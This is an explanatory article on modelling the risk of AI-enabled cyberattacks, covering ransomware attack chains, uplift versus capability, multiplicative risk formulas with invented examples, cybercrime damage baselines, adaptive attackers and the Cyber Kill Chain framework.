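# AI-enabled cyberattacks as a risk domain: threat taxonomies, capability benchmarks and quantitative risk models

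## How a cyberattack unfolds and how its risk can be calculated

An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on computer systems in which the attacker uses artificial intelligence for part of the work. At present, the AI is usually a language model, a program that produces text and computer code on request, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Criminals were breaking into companies long before such models existed, so the total damage from cybercrime is a poor measure of the harm AI adds. Several research groups now try to quantify that added harm. They take a list of the steps in an attack from a catalogue such as the Cyber Kill Chain or MITRE ATT&CK, test what models can do on standard sets of tasks (benchmarks), and combine the two in a risk model, a calculation used to estimate yearly damage.

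Following one attack from beginning to end makes it easier to see what a risk calculation has to capture. Ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay, is a good example because it is common. It accounts for 48% of the more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study by the American telecoms company Verizon.

### An ordinary ransomware attack

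A hypothetical wholesaler of kitchen equipment has 60 employees, a part-time technician and a server that lets staff work from home. Its attackers did not single it out. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* cites Verizon's analysts as saying that many attacks on small firms are opportunistic, and that a victim's industry and revenue matter less than whether its passwords have leaked or its equipment is outdated.

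The attacker first needs a way in. One way is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. The code or input that takes advantage of the flaw is an exploit. The wholesaler's server has such a flaw, and the technician has not yet installed the repair, or patch, that the manufacturer has published. Such delays are common. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that criminals already use, and that the median repair took 43 days. The attacker could also have tried phishing, a message from a false sender that gets an employee to give away a password or open a harmful file. Excluding breaches caused by employees' own errors and abuses, attackers got in through exploited vulnerabilities in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data, phishing in 16% and the abuse of login details in 13%. Some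 attackers instead buy access from a broker who has already broken in.

Once inside, the attacker installs malware (any software written to do harm) to keep the connection open. At this point the attacker controls one machine, with the rights of an ordinary user. The next step is privilege escalation, which means gaining the rights of an administrator, who can read other people's files and switch off protective software. The attacker then moves from the first compromised computer to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. At the wholesaler, the attacker is looking for the file server and the backups. Much of this can look like routine maintenance. According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the criminals behind the Medusa ransomware family often work with legitimate tools, including the remote-management software that a company's own technicians might use.

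The attacker first copies the payroll and the customer contracts to a computer elsewhere, then runs the ransomware, which encrypts the wholesaler's files so that nobody can read them without the key. The attacker leaves a note demanding money both for the key and for keeping the stolen documents private, which security specialists call double extortion.

The person who attacks the wholesaler probably did not write the ransomware. Medusa's developers supply theirs as a service to partners known as affiliates, according to *#StopRansomware* (2025), an advisory that the US government bodies CISA, FBI and HHS updated in August 2026. This division of labour matters for judging what AI adds.

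The wholesaler must decide whether to pay the ransom. In Verizon's data, 69% of victims did not pay, and the median payment among the rest was $139,875. The security company Sophos (2026) reports that 48% paid, but it counts only organisations whose files the attackers had encrypted, and those have more reason to pay. Whether or not it pays, the wholesaler cannot take orders for a week. In the insurance claims behind Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), interrupted business has the highest median of any type of loss, about $90,000.

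The attack could have failed at any point. The technician might have installed the patch in time, or an alarm might have gone off when someone copied the payroll at three in the morning. Sophos found that, among organisations with 100 to 250 employees, 34% stopped the attack before encryption or extortion. The Center for Internet Security's *Renew Your Ransomware Defense with CISA's Updated Guidance* points out that ransomware groups change their tools from one incident to the next but follow largely the same steps. Such a sequence of steps towards a goal is called an attack chain, and its regularity provides a basis for calculating risk.

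### Where a language model comes in

The simplest help an AI model can give an attacker is advice. The attacker asks what an error message means, or which of thousands of stolen documents would most embarrass the company, and does the rest by hand. A model can also draft a phishing message in good Portuguese for an attacker who doesn't speak the language. This kind of help is most useful to people who lack a skill and adds little for those who already have it.

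A model can also write code, such as a program that sorts stolen files or a new version of malware. The attacker still has to run the code, check whether it works and give any errors back to the model.

An agent removes the need for a person to carry commands and results back and forth. It is a language model inside a program that passes the model's commands to real tools and returns the results, so the model can choose its next command. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or gets stuck, and a person may check in only occasionally. Agents change the economics of an attack more than advice from a model does, because one person can run many agents at once.

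Until recently, attackers seem to have used AI in fairly conventional ways. In Verizon's data from October 2024 to November 2025, the median attacker researched or used AI help with 15 documented methods, and some did so with 40 or 50. Most AI-assisted malware used methods already common in existing malware, with a median of 55 known examples, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved methods with one known example or none. This is only mildly comforting, because familiar attacks can happen more often when they take less effort.

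### Capability, uplift and risk

Capability is what a model can do, such as solve a particular security puzzle in a test. Uplift is how much using AI changes the volume, success or impact of an attacker's work. Risk is how likely harm is and how large it would be. People often confuse the three in public debate about AI and hacking.

Writing working ransomware from scratch is an impressive capability for a model, but it gives almost no uplift to a Medusa affiliate, who already has working ransomware. A model that programs badly but writes persuasive Portuguese might help the same affiliate far more. A large uplift also does not always mean a large risk. If it helps a single group that attacks twice a year, it may add less harm than a slight improvement that thousands of criminals use every day.

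Measuring uplift therefore requires a baseline risk, which is the estimated risk when attackers get no significant help from AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) call the difference between this baseline and the risk with AI the marginal risk. They criticize AI companies' safety rules for setting limits on capabilities, which are only the source of the risk, without measuring the risk itself.

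### The formula

To measure it, the same researchers, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, multiply four quantities, which they call risk factors:

**expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success**

FAIR, an established method for quantifying cyber risk that is older than language models, likewise works from how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how much a loss costs, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Murray and colleagues split the frequency of attacks into two factors because AI might affect each separately, by drawing new people into crime and by letting existing criminals work faster.

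"Expected" here means averaged over many possible years, so the harm per success must be an average too. In this field, the average is far above the typical loss because a few losses are enormous. In Verizon's impact study, the median paid-out insurance claim was about $83,000, while the average was at least $1 million. Using the median in the formula would give an answer more than ten times too low.

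Now for an example, in which every number is invented. Fifty criminal groups each attack 40 small companies a year, which makes 2,000 attempts. A successful attack costs the victim $200,000 on average. (Nine victims might lose $40,000 each and the tenth $1.64 million.) An attack has five steps, and the groups must complete all of them:

- getting into the network: 20%
- gaining administrator rights: 50%
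- reaching the file server: 60%
- copying the data: 80%
- encrypting the files: 95%

These are conditional probabilities. The 50% for administrator rights means that half of the attempts *that get in* go on to gain them; attempts that never get in do not enter into it. That is why the figures can simply be multiplied. Of 2,000 attempts, 400 get into the network, 200 gain administrator rights, 120 reach the file server, 96 copy the data and about 91 encrypt the files. The probability of success is

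0.20 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.0456,

or 4.56%, and the expected annual harm is 50 × 40 × 0.0456 × $200,000, about $18.2 million. This is the baseline.

Then a language model arrives and improves one step, leaving everything else as it was:

| Invented case | Chance that the whole attack succeeds | Successful attacks a year | Expected annual harm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no AI | 4.56% | 91 | $18.2 million | |
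| Encryption rises from 95% to 100% | 4.80% | 96 | $19.2 million | +5% |
| Getting in rises from 20% to 25% | 5.70% | 114 | $22.8 million | +25% |
| Getting in rises from 20% to 40% | 9.12% | 182 | $36.5 million | +100% |

The harm grows by the ratio between a step's new success probability and its old one, so an increase of five percentage points matters more at a step that usually fails. Raising the first step's success rate from 20% to 25% adds 25% to the harm, while raising the last step's from 95% to 100% adds only about 5%. A perfect model could multiply the harm by five at a step with a 20% success rate, but it could do little at the encryption step, where 91 of the 96 attempts that get that far each year already succeed.

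A bottleneck is a step where attackers often fail or spend much effort. The bottleneck can shift from one step to another. If AI raised the chance of getting in to 90%, gaining administrator rights, still at 50%, would become the weakest step, and further help would matter most there. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to real attack data in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They use the same logic to save work by not breaking a nearly certain step into smaller parts, since the extra detail would hardly change the result.

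AI help with an easy step can still raise the risk by saving time. Copying and sorting the data, for example, might nearly always succeed but take a group two weeks. If a model does it in an afternoon, the group has time for more victims, even if no probability in the list changes. If attempts per group rise from 40 to 60, the expected harm goes up by half, to $27.4 million. If the chance of getting in also doubles, the two effects multiply and the harm is three times the original, or $54.7 million. Murray and colleagues distinguish efficacy uplift (a better chance of success), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims). Target uplift could make each successful attack more costly, since the median claim in Verizon's impact study is about $38,000 for small and medium-sized businesses and $283,000 for large enterprises.

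The arithmetic is crude in places. It counts an attack as a success only if all five steps succeed. The five attempts a year that end with stolen data but no encryption are therefore counted as harmless, although the attackers could still threaten to publish the data. Murray and colleagues accept this simplification to reduce the number of quantities someone has to estimate. Errors in the probabilities also multiply. If an analyst sets each of the five probabilities 10% too high, the total will be 61% too high, before any error in the number of attackers or the size of the losses.

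### The precedent from nuclear safety

The method comes from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for accidents too rare to count. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, commercial reactors of the kind it covered had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. The researchers, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, therefore had to calculate the probability of a meltdown from the probabilities of the events that could lead to one. They used event trees, which start from an initial failure and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. The five-step attack above is one path through such a tree. They also used fault trees, which start from the failure of a system and work back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. The study estimated one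 meltdown per 20,000 years of operation for each reactor. Critics attacked the estimate, and an outside review led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but judged that their margins of error were greatly understated. In January 1979 the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and declared the overall risk figure unreliable, but it did not reject the method. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later involved a small loss of coolant and mistakes by operators, both of which WASH-1400 had identified as significant, as the agency's historian Thomas Wellock recounts in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*. Investigators of the accident called for wider use of risk assessment, and by the time of *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), the NRC's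 official policy was to increase that use as far as methods and data allowed, alongside the older engineering rules.

The NRC's 1979 instructions to its staff apply fairly well to the wholesaler's case. Staff could use the estimates in WASH-1400 to compare designs, taking the criticisms into account, but not as the main basis for a decision. In the invented wholesaler example, doubling the attackers' chance of getting in doubles the harm whether there are 50 criminal groups or 5,000, as long as AI leaves the other factors unchanged. A bad guess about the number of groups would therefore change the $36.5 million estimate but not the ratio. How much further reactor methods apply to AI is open to dispute. Jackson and colleagues take WASH-1400 as an inspiration but think its methods fit AI only in part, because engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail, and nobody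 can do that for a general-purpose model in use in the world.

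## The case for and against modelling cyber misuse in numbers

Reactor risk methods may fit AI poorly overall but still fit some AI risks better than others. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to turn test results into probabilities in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They chose AI-enabled cyberattacks because the field already had established benchmarks and taxonomies of attack steps. The elements these taxonomies have in common can serve as building blocks in a risk model.

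Taxonomies are useful to modellers because they supply a common set of attack steps. Someone modelling an attack on the kitchen wholesaler can use the same steps as a colleague modelling an attack on a hospital. Either can then reuse the other's estimate for lateral movement, and a benchmark designer can write a test for that step. Modellers can also merge categories, as Murray and colleagues did when they combined four from ATT&CK, including lateral movement and the removal of data, into one step so that experts had fewer numbers to estimate.

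The benchmarks are a weaker reason. Murray and colleagues themselves said that no cybersecurity benchmark at the time linked a score to a concrete threat, such as whether a model could carry out a ransomware attack alone. They had to ask specialists what the scores meant, and the specialists disagreed about whether solving security puzzles shows much about real malware work. Benchmarks also become less informative as models near the maximum score. By July 2026 models could solve about 93% of the one Murray and colleagues had used, and Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) rejected it as an indicator of risk for that reason in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

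### Frequent, countable and testable

Another argument for starting with cyber is that attacks happen all the time, so modellers have incidents to learn from, whereas Rasmussen's team had no meltdowns to study. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), to which Americans report online crime, received almost 3,000 complaints a day in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

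But the frequent incidents are ordinary crimes. In a July 2026 report listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, Matthew van der Merwe considers a catastrophic attack on the US power grid. It would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. Analysts can't estimate the probability of such an event from past incidents. They would have to calculate it from the probabilities of its component events, as Rasmussen did.

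Many of the harms can also be measured in dollars, such as ransoms, stolen money and technicians' invoices, so an analyst can add them up and compare one kind of attack with another. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a paper for the research organisation GovAI, counts three kinds of cost: money that criminals steal or extort, the cost of responding to an attack, and spending on defence. It leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and revenue lost while a business is interrupted, although interruption was the costliest type of loss in the insurance claims that Verizon studied. It also leaves out the distress of fraud victims, the loss of public trust and harm to national security, which, according to the paper, may well exceed the direct costs. A model in dollars will therefore tend to understate the importance of espionage relative to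 ransomware, partly because victims of espionage may never find out what was taken.

Testing is easier too. Researchers can let a model attack a simulated network with no connection to the outside world, so nobody is at risk, and a program can check whether the model reached its goal. They can repeat the test as often as their budget allows. However, some parts of a criminal's work are much easier to score than others. It is simpler to check whether a model recovered a hidden string than to score how well it stays unnoticed for three weeks or judges how much a victim can pay. Anterola and colleagues regard results from a simulated corporate network as the best public evidence of whether a model can carry out a long attack, but not as a direct estimate of how often criminals would succeed.

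### Biological weapons and loss of control

The case for modelling cyber misuse in numbers looks stronger when compared with other risks. Anterola and colleagues applied the same basic formula to cyberattacks and biological attacks. They argue that for cyberattacks, observations can inform estimates of the attempts, the chance of success and the harm. Analysts can correct a wrong estimate using counts of known software flaws, reports of breaches and records of how far AI models get in simulated networks.

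Risk modellers have no such data for biological attacks. There have been effectively no sophisticated attacks in modern times, nobody has observed a complete success, and the harm is a hypothetical number of casualties. Specialists can still estimate the probability of each step, with margins of error, but they have no outcomes to check those estimates against. Anterola and colleagues therefore concluded that they could not yet set a numerical threshold for biological risk, though they did propose one for cyber.

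The steps of a biological attack also differ from those of a cyberattack, because the bottlenecks are physical barriers and skills that people acquire in a laboratory. A model could help a great deal with reading and planning but hardly change the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation is already eroding those barriers, so they may not remain bottlenecks. Most tests measure knowledge and planning, and Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers the whole sequence, is accepted by several companies and is still hard enough to distinguish between models. In one controlled exercise, the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. However, the exercise scored whole plans, so it gives no probabilities for the separate steps.

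Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, is "by definition unprecedented", as Murray and colleagues put it. Anterola and colleagues had a similar difficulty with AI that automates AI research, which they think could make loss of control more likely. They judged it infeasible to model the harm and proposed measuring the speed of AI progress instead. An AI model crosses their threshold if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

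These comparisons make cyber modelling look slightly better than it is. For their own cyber model, Anterola and colleagues divided Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate of $500 billion in global damage among ten kinds of attack. They chose the attempts, success rates and losses to add up to that total, and they say that these are their own assumptions. The model's agreement with the total is therefore no evidence that its parts are right. Cyber's advantage is that researchers could check such numbers against data, but for the most part they have not yet done so.

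### What FAIR and insurers had already learned

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) calculates the frequency of losses from the frequency of attacks and the target's vulnerability. If the wholesaler expects ten attacks a year and 5% of them succeed, it should expect one loss every two years. At $200,000 per loss, that is $100,000 a year.

In practice nobody knows that there will be ten attacks, so the analyst gives a range for each factor, perhaps 3 to 40 attacks. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. The result is a spread of possible yearly losses, from which the wholesaler can see how likely a ruinous year is as well as what an average one costs.

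The method is only as good as the ranges, and the frequency is the hard part. Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, explain that good data on any particular kind of attack are scarce and that FAIR includes no complete procedure for collecting them. Researchers have studied the size of losses widely, particularly for insurance, but estimates of their likelihood remain largely qualitative in both universities and industry. That is roughly what one would expect, since an insurer has a file on every claim it pays but sees little of the attacks that came to nothing. Even the claims are unsteady. Peters and Eian cite a rise of roughly 40% in 2024 alone, so the previous year's count would have been a poor forecast. (Some of the rise might simply reflect more policies.)

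Peters and Eian, of the Norwegian security company Mnemonic, tried to estimate the frequency of security incidents from data that companies already collect. They had 12 weeks of records from 110,924 computers in 23 organisations, including each machine's exposure, software flaws and protections. Their statistical model used these records to predict which machines would be involved in an incident the following week. Given one machine that went on to have an incident and one that did not, the model ranked the first as riskier about 90% of the time.

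That is a good result. The model's accuracy of more than 99.8% is less impressive, because only 0.134% of the weekly observations involved an incident, and a model that always predicted "no incident" would score about the same. The study supports the view that attacks follow patterns a model can learn, at least a week ahead and among the customers of one security company. It does not cover the size of losses. Forecasting a year of attacks on a whole economy is much harder, particularly if the attackers' tools are changing. Jackson and colleagues point out that the older methods assume human attackers with fairly stable habits. FAIR has inputs for the number of attacks and how often they succeed, but no method for working out how a particular AI ability would change either.

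### How much damage there is to begin with

To turn a percentage of uplift into dollars, an analyst needs a baseline, and the published ones differ by a factor of about 500. The losses that victims report to the FBI are at the low end and came to $16.6 billion in 2024. FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026) puts the 2025 total at $20.877 billion, from 1,008,597 complaints. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) gives a forecast near the high end, $10.5 trillion for 2025, which the company has been compounding upward from $3 trillion in 2015.

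Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates and arrived at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They added three amounts:

- **Businesses, about $200 billion.** In a British government survey, 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of those had suffered real consequences. The worst incident cost the affected businesses £8,260 on average. Spread over all businesses, that is about $726 each. The researchers tripled it to allow for other incidents in the same year, then scaled it up to all British businesses, the public sector and the world.
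- **Individuals, about $200 billion.** A 2020 survey of some 10,000 American adults implied an average loss of $49 per person from six kinds of cybercrime. The researchers adjusted this for inflation and for crimes that the survey didn't cover, and again scaled it up to the world.
- **Defence, about $100 billion.** The world spends around $200 billion a year on cybersecurity. Since some of that pays for cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes, they counted half.

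The estimate is careful, but it depends heavily on a few guesses. The tripling is a subjective judgement, and without it the business share would fall to about $60 billion. For individuals, the calculation assumes that the six crimes make up 30% of cybercrime against people, although their share in 2024 was 14% according to the same report. Using 14% would raise the individual losses to about $440 billion and the total to about $740 billion. Either change would leave the total inside the interval, which is a fair reason to quote the interval rather than the $500 billion.

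This estimate is higher than the FBI's count largely because most people who complain to the FBI are in the United States, most victims never complain, and the FBI's total leaves out the costs of response and defence. Lukosiute and colleagues show how much the first two could matter. The world economy is 3.8 times the size of the US economy, and a former head of IC3 said that only 10% to 12% of victims reported in 2016. Multiplying the FBI's $16.6 billion by 3.8 and then by 10 gives $631 billion. If 90% of victims reported, the result would be $70 billion. The basis for the 10% is unclear, although British estimates of reporting rates are similar. Multiplying by 10 also assumes that unreported losses are as large on average as reported ones, but people who lose large sums are probably more likely to complain.

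Some of the estimates in the trillions come from models that were not built to estimate actual yearly losses. Lukosiute and colleagues examined three that RAND published in 2018, the highest of which gives $22.5 trillion, or about 22% of the world's output. Two of the three don't include the probability that an attack occurs, and one of those two counts every asset as exposed, including cornfields. The model with the highest estimate assumes that every business in an industry loses the same share of revenue as the businesses in a database of unusually costly incidents.

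The FBI's total also includes little of the kind of hacking that the wholesaler suffered. Infosecurity Magazine attributes more than $17.7 billion of the 2025 losses to fraud. IC3's own list puts investment fraud first, at $8.6 billion, and data breaches at $435 million. Security Point Break (2026) reports just $32.3 million in ransomware losses from more than 3,600 complaints. That is about $9,000 per complaint, whereas the median ransom in Verizon's data was nearly $140,000 among those who paid. The FBI warns that victims often leave out downtime and repairs. A ransomware model based on the FBI's number would start far too low, and one based on $500 billion would include online shopping scams. The baseline has to match the risk scenario, meaning the combination of attacker, target and method under study.

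None of these totals can show whether AI is making cybercrime worse. On the central estimate, a 20% rise caused by AI would add $100 billion a year, which is small next to the estimate's $900 billion-wide interval. Losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*, but complaints also rose 17%. The increase in losses might come from AI, a boom in cryptocurrency fraud or victims' greater willingness to report. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for narrower signs, such as AI-written code in malware samples, criminals' discussions of AI tools and changes in whom scam operations hire.

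### Missing failures and ageing records

The formula uses the chance that an attack succeeds, which can't be calculated without counting the attacks that fail. Breach reports mostly cover attacks that succeeded. Suppose that half of the 2,000 attempts in the invented example fail at the first step and nobody notices. The analyst sees 1,000 attempts and 400 intrusions, and concludes that 40% of attempts succeed when the true figure is 20%.

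An analyst who counts too few attempts and assumes too high a success rate can still get the baseline number of intrusions right, because the two errors cancel. However, the inflated success rate leads the analyst to underestimate how much AI could add. If the true rate is 20%, a model that made every attempt succeed would multiply intrusions by five, but an analyst who starts from 40% would put the limit at two and a half.

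Collecting data that include failures is part of the answer. Peters and Eian's records cover hundreds of thousands of weekly observations in which nothing happened, and researchers who test models in simulated networks can log every failed attempt. Surveys such as the British one count victims who never went to the police, but no survey can count those who don't know they are victims. Lukosiute and colleagues give the example of Volt Typhoon, a campaign by Chinese state hackers who in some cases kept their access for up to five years before anyone discovered it. This problem affects models of ordinary extortion less, because ransomware gangs have to make themselves known to their victims to get paid.

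Even complete data become outdated. The six crimes in the American survey made up 30% of cybercrime against individuals in 2019 and, by the researchers' own figure, 14% five years later. Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe expected attacks that did not involve AI to become increasingly hard to find, since criminals use AI in ways that outsiders cannot see and databases of software flaws typically do not record whether it was involved. The cleanest baseline therefore comes from before criminals had capable models, and it becomes more outdated each year.

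Controlled experiments could directly measure how much an AI model helps people carry out cyberattacks. Researchers would recruit participants, give some of them the model and compare their success with that of the rest. However, volunteers with a few hours to spare may not behave like criminals who depend on the income. The sequence of steps in an attack probably goes out of date more slowly than the rates do, so a risk model's structure may remain useful even when most of its numbers need replacing.

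### Attackers who change their plans

The deepest objection to borrowing reactor methods is probably that attackers, unlike worn-out pumps, can learn something about which defences have just been checked and then attack elsewhere.

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that a formula US agencies used for protecting infrastructure from terrorists can lead to poor decisions about where to spend money on protection. The formula multiplies threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage). Researchers now use nearly the same formula for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

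One problem is that the factors are connected. Suppose half of the small companies in the invented example have weak defences, where 38% of attempts succeed, and half have strong ones, where 2% do. The average is 20%, so 2,000 attempts at random targets produce 400 intrusions. If the attackers instead aim 90% of their attempts at the weak companies, they get in 688 times, but multiplying the number of attempts by the average vulnerability still gives 400.

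Attackers also respond to whatever the defenders do. Suppose that 20% of phishing attempts get in and 16% of attempts with exploits do, so all the attackers use phishing. The defenders can afford one of two programmes:

| Invented programme | Phishing gets in | Exploits get in | Intrusions if attackers keep phishing | Intrusions if attackers take the better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 16% | 400 | 400 |
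| Everything on phishing | 5% | 16% | 100 | 320 |
| Money on both | 12% | 12% | 240 | 240 |

An analyst who assumes that attackers won't change their methods recommends spending the whole budget on phishing defences and predicts 100 intrusions. The attackers switch to exploits and get in 320 times. Spending on defences against both routes would have been better, but the simple formula ranks that option second.

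Cox's proposed remedy, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, is a two-level model. The analyst works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence with the least bad result. The last column of the table is a small example of this. The analyst therefore has to know what attackers want, what they know and how quickly they can switch. Assuming that they always find the best response would be too pessimistic for many criminals, who have habits and limited skills. Verizon's finding that most AI-assisted malware used familiar methods is consistent with this, though habits may weaken as AI makes it easier to learn new methods.

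The objection is weaker when the question is how much harm occurs now, because observed attack rates already reflect attackers' choices, including their preference for weak companies. It applies again when the question is how much harm a new AI model would add. Suppose a model raised the success rate of exploits from 16% to 40% and there were no new defences. A calculation that assumed every attacker kept using phishing would find no extra harm, but attackers who switched to exploits would break in 800 times instead of 400.

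AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws, so a model that includes only the help to attackers will overstate the net harm. Lukosiute and colleagues expect the benefits to defenders to be uneven, because large companies and rich countries account for most security spending. A small business with a part-time technician might benefit little.

More elaborate models can include some of this. A Bayesian network, for example, is a diagram of factors in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. It can include defences as well as attackers' abilities. But the standard kind allows no loops, as Jackson and colleagues note, so it cannot directly represent attackers responding to a defence and defenders then responding to them.

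## The Cyber Kill Chain and Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

The Cyber Kill Chain is one of the best-known ways of dividing a cyberattack into steps. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three employees of the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, set it out in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They were worried about well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal military and commercial secrets, which the industry calls advanced persistent threats. When an attack fails, these groups adjust and try again. Antivirus programs and patches did little against them, because the groups wrote their own malware and used flaws that nobody else knew about.

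### Seven phases

"Kill chain" is a military term. US targeting doctrine divides a strike into six steps: find the target, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon, engage and assess the result. It is a chain because a failure at any step stops the whole strike. Analysts had also applied the idea to enemies, for example by following roadside bombs from the financing to the explosion and looking for places to intervene. Hutchins and colleagues did the same for intruders in a computer network:

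| Phase | What the attacker does | Ways to detect it | Ways to block, hinder or mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses and researches a target | Analysis of website visits | Firewall rules |
| Weaponization | Packs an exploit and remote-control malware into, say, a PDF | Network monitoring | Automatic blocking of suspicious traffic |
| Delivery | Gets the package to the target | An alert employee | Web filters, antivirus |
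| Exploitation | Triggers the code, through a software flaw or by fooling a user | Monitoring of the computer | Patches |
| Installation | Installs malware that keeps access open | Monitoring of the computer | Antivirus |
| Command and control | Sends instructions to the compromised computer | Network monitoring | Firewall rules, redirected connections |
| Actions on objectives | Steals or damages data, or moves to other computers | Activity logs | Decoy systems |

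The defences in the table come from a grid in the same paper, which sorts them by six verbs from military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation phase, for example, monitoring software can detect an exploit, a patch denies it anything to exploit, and a memory protection built into the operating system can disrupt it once it starts. A company can fill in the grid with its own defences and see where it has none. (The "destroy" column is empty, perhaps because a private company has few lawful ways to destroy an attacker's equipment.)

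The paper's central claim is that "just one mitigation" breaks the chain, because an intruder has to complete every phase. Hutchins and colleagues concluded from this that such attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders, contrary to the usual view. The risk formula follows the same logic, since the probability that an attack succeeds is a product, which is zero if any factor is zero.

Real defences rarely bring a factor down to zero, though. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the defences at each of the seven phases stop one in five of the attempts that reach them. Only 21% of attempts get through all seven, so seven weak defences together make a fairly strong one. But an attacker who tries ten times has about a 90% chance of getting through at least once, if the odds stay the same each time.

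According to the paper, the odds should not stay the same, because defenders can learn from every attempt. It illustrates this with three attempts by the same group over seven months. In December the defenders block a malicious delivery, analyse it and find an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't patched. In March the group gets past the filters with new packaging and a new delivery route, but it reuses the exploit, which the defenders now know. By June the defenders have defences in place for most of the phases.

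New tools for every phase are expensive, so attackers reuse what they have. A defender who recognises the reused parts forces them to replace everything. Defenders therefore aim to raise the attacker's costs, which Google DeepMind later tried to measure. This strategy only works if defenders study failed attacks as closely as successful ones.

### Objections and successors

Most of what happened to the kitchen wholesaler, from the theft of administrator rights to the encryption of the files, belongs to the seventh phase. Six of the Cyber Kill Chain's seven phases cover getting in and setting up a connection, whereas only one of the five steps in the invented ransomware attack covers getting in. The consulting firm Crowe lists among the framework's limits that it puts too much weight on the perimeter, the boundary between a company's network and the outside world, and too little on what follows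 the exploit. If an AI model were very good at lateral movement but useless at copying data unnoticed, a risk modeller using the seven phases could not record the two facts separately.

The emphasis was partly deliberate. Hutchins and colleagues complained that the usual response to an incident began only after the exploit had worked, which made it look as if defenders were always too late. They wanted companies to catch attacks earlier. Early users also considered the later phases. MITRE (2012), the non-profit organisation behind ATT&CK, recommended detection, response and protection of the most important systems once an exploit had worked.

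The framework's reliance on malware is harder to defend. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password may not need to build, deliver or install any malware, and a dishonest employee with a legitimate account can skip even more steps. Malone (2016), in *Using An Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model To Increase Attack Resiliency*, quotes the security specialist Patrick Reidy as saying that the model is excellent for attacks from outside but "doesn't exactly work for insider threats". Malone's extended version includes a separate chain for how attackers manipulate the system they are targeting.

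The kill chain's fixed order is also a problem, because attackers no longer go through every stage, as Microsoft points out in an introduction to the subject. An analyst can handle a skipped stage in a risk calculation by giving it a probability of 100%, but alternative routes are a bigger problem. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting in by email and, when that fails, a 15% chance with a stolen password, the combined chance is 32%. Multiplying probabilities along a single chain can't produce that figure, so the analyst needs a branching tree of the kind that reactor engineers use.

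The most thorough fix is probably the Unified Kill Chain, which Paul Pols developed in a master's thesis. According to Microsoft, Pols worked on it in 2017 with the security company Fox-IT and Leiden University, and it combines elements of the Cyber Kill Chain and ATT&CK into 18 stages. Packt's *The Unified Kill Chain*, an excerpt from a book on ransomware, describes three groups of stages: gaining a foothold, spreading through the network and acting on the objective. The wholesaler's attacker would go through all three groups.

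The additions include social engineering, which means manipulating people, and pivoting, which means using a compromised computer as a relay to reach others that the attacker can't contact directly. According to notes on the thesis's white paper, *Unified Kill Chain*, Pols favours defence in depth at the phases that occur most often, wherever they come in the attack, whereas Lockheed Martin's researchers wanted to stop attacks as early as possible. Pols's advice seems better for a company that has to assume somebody will get in eventually.

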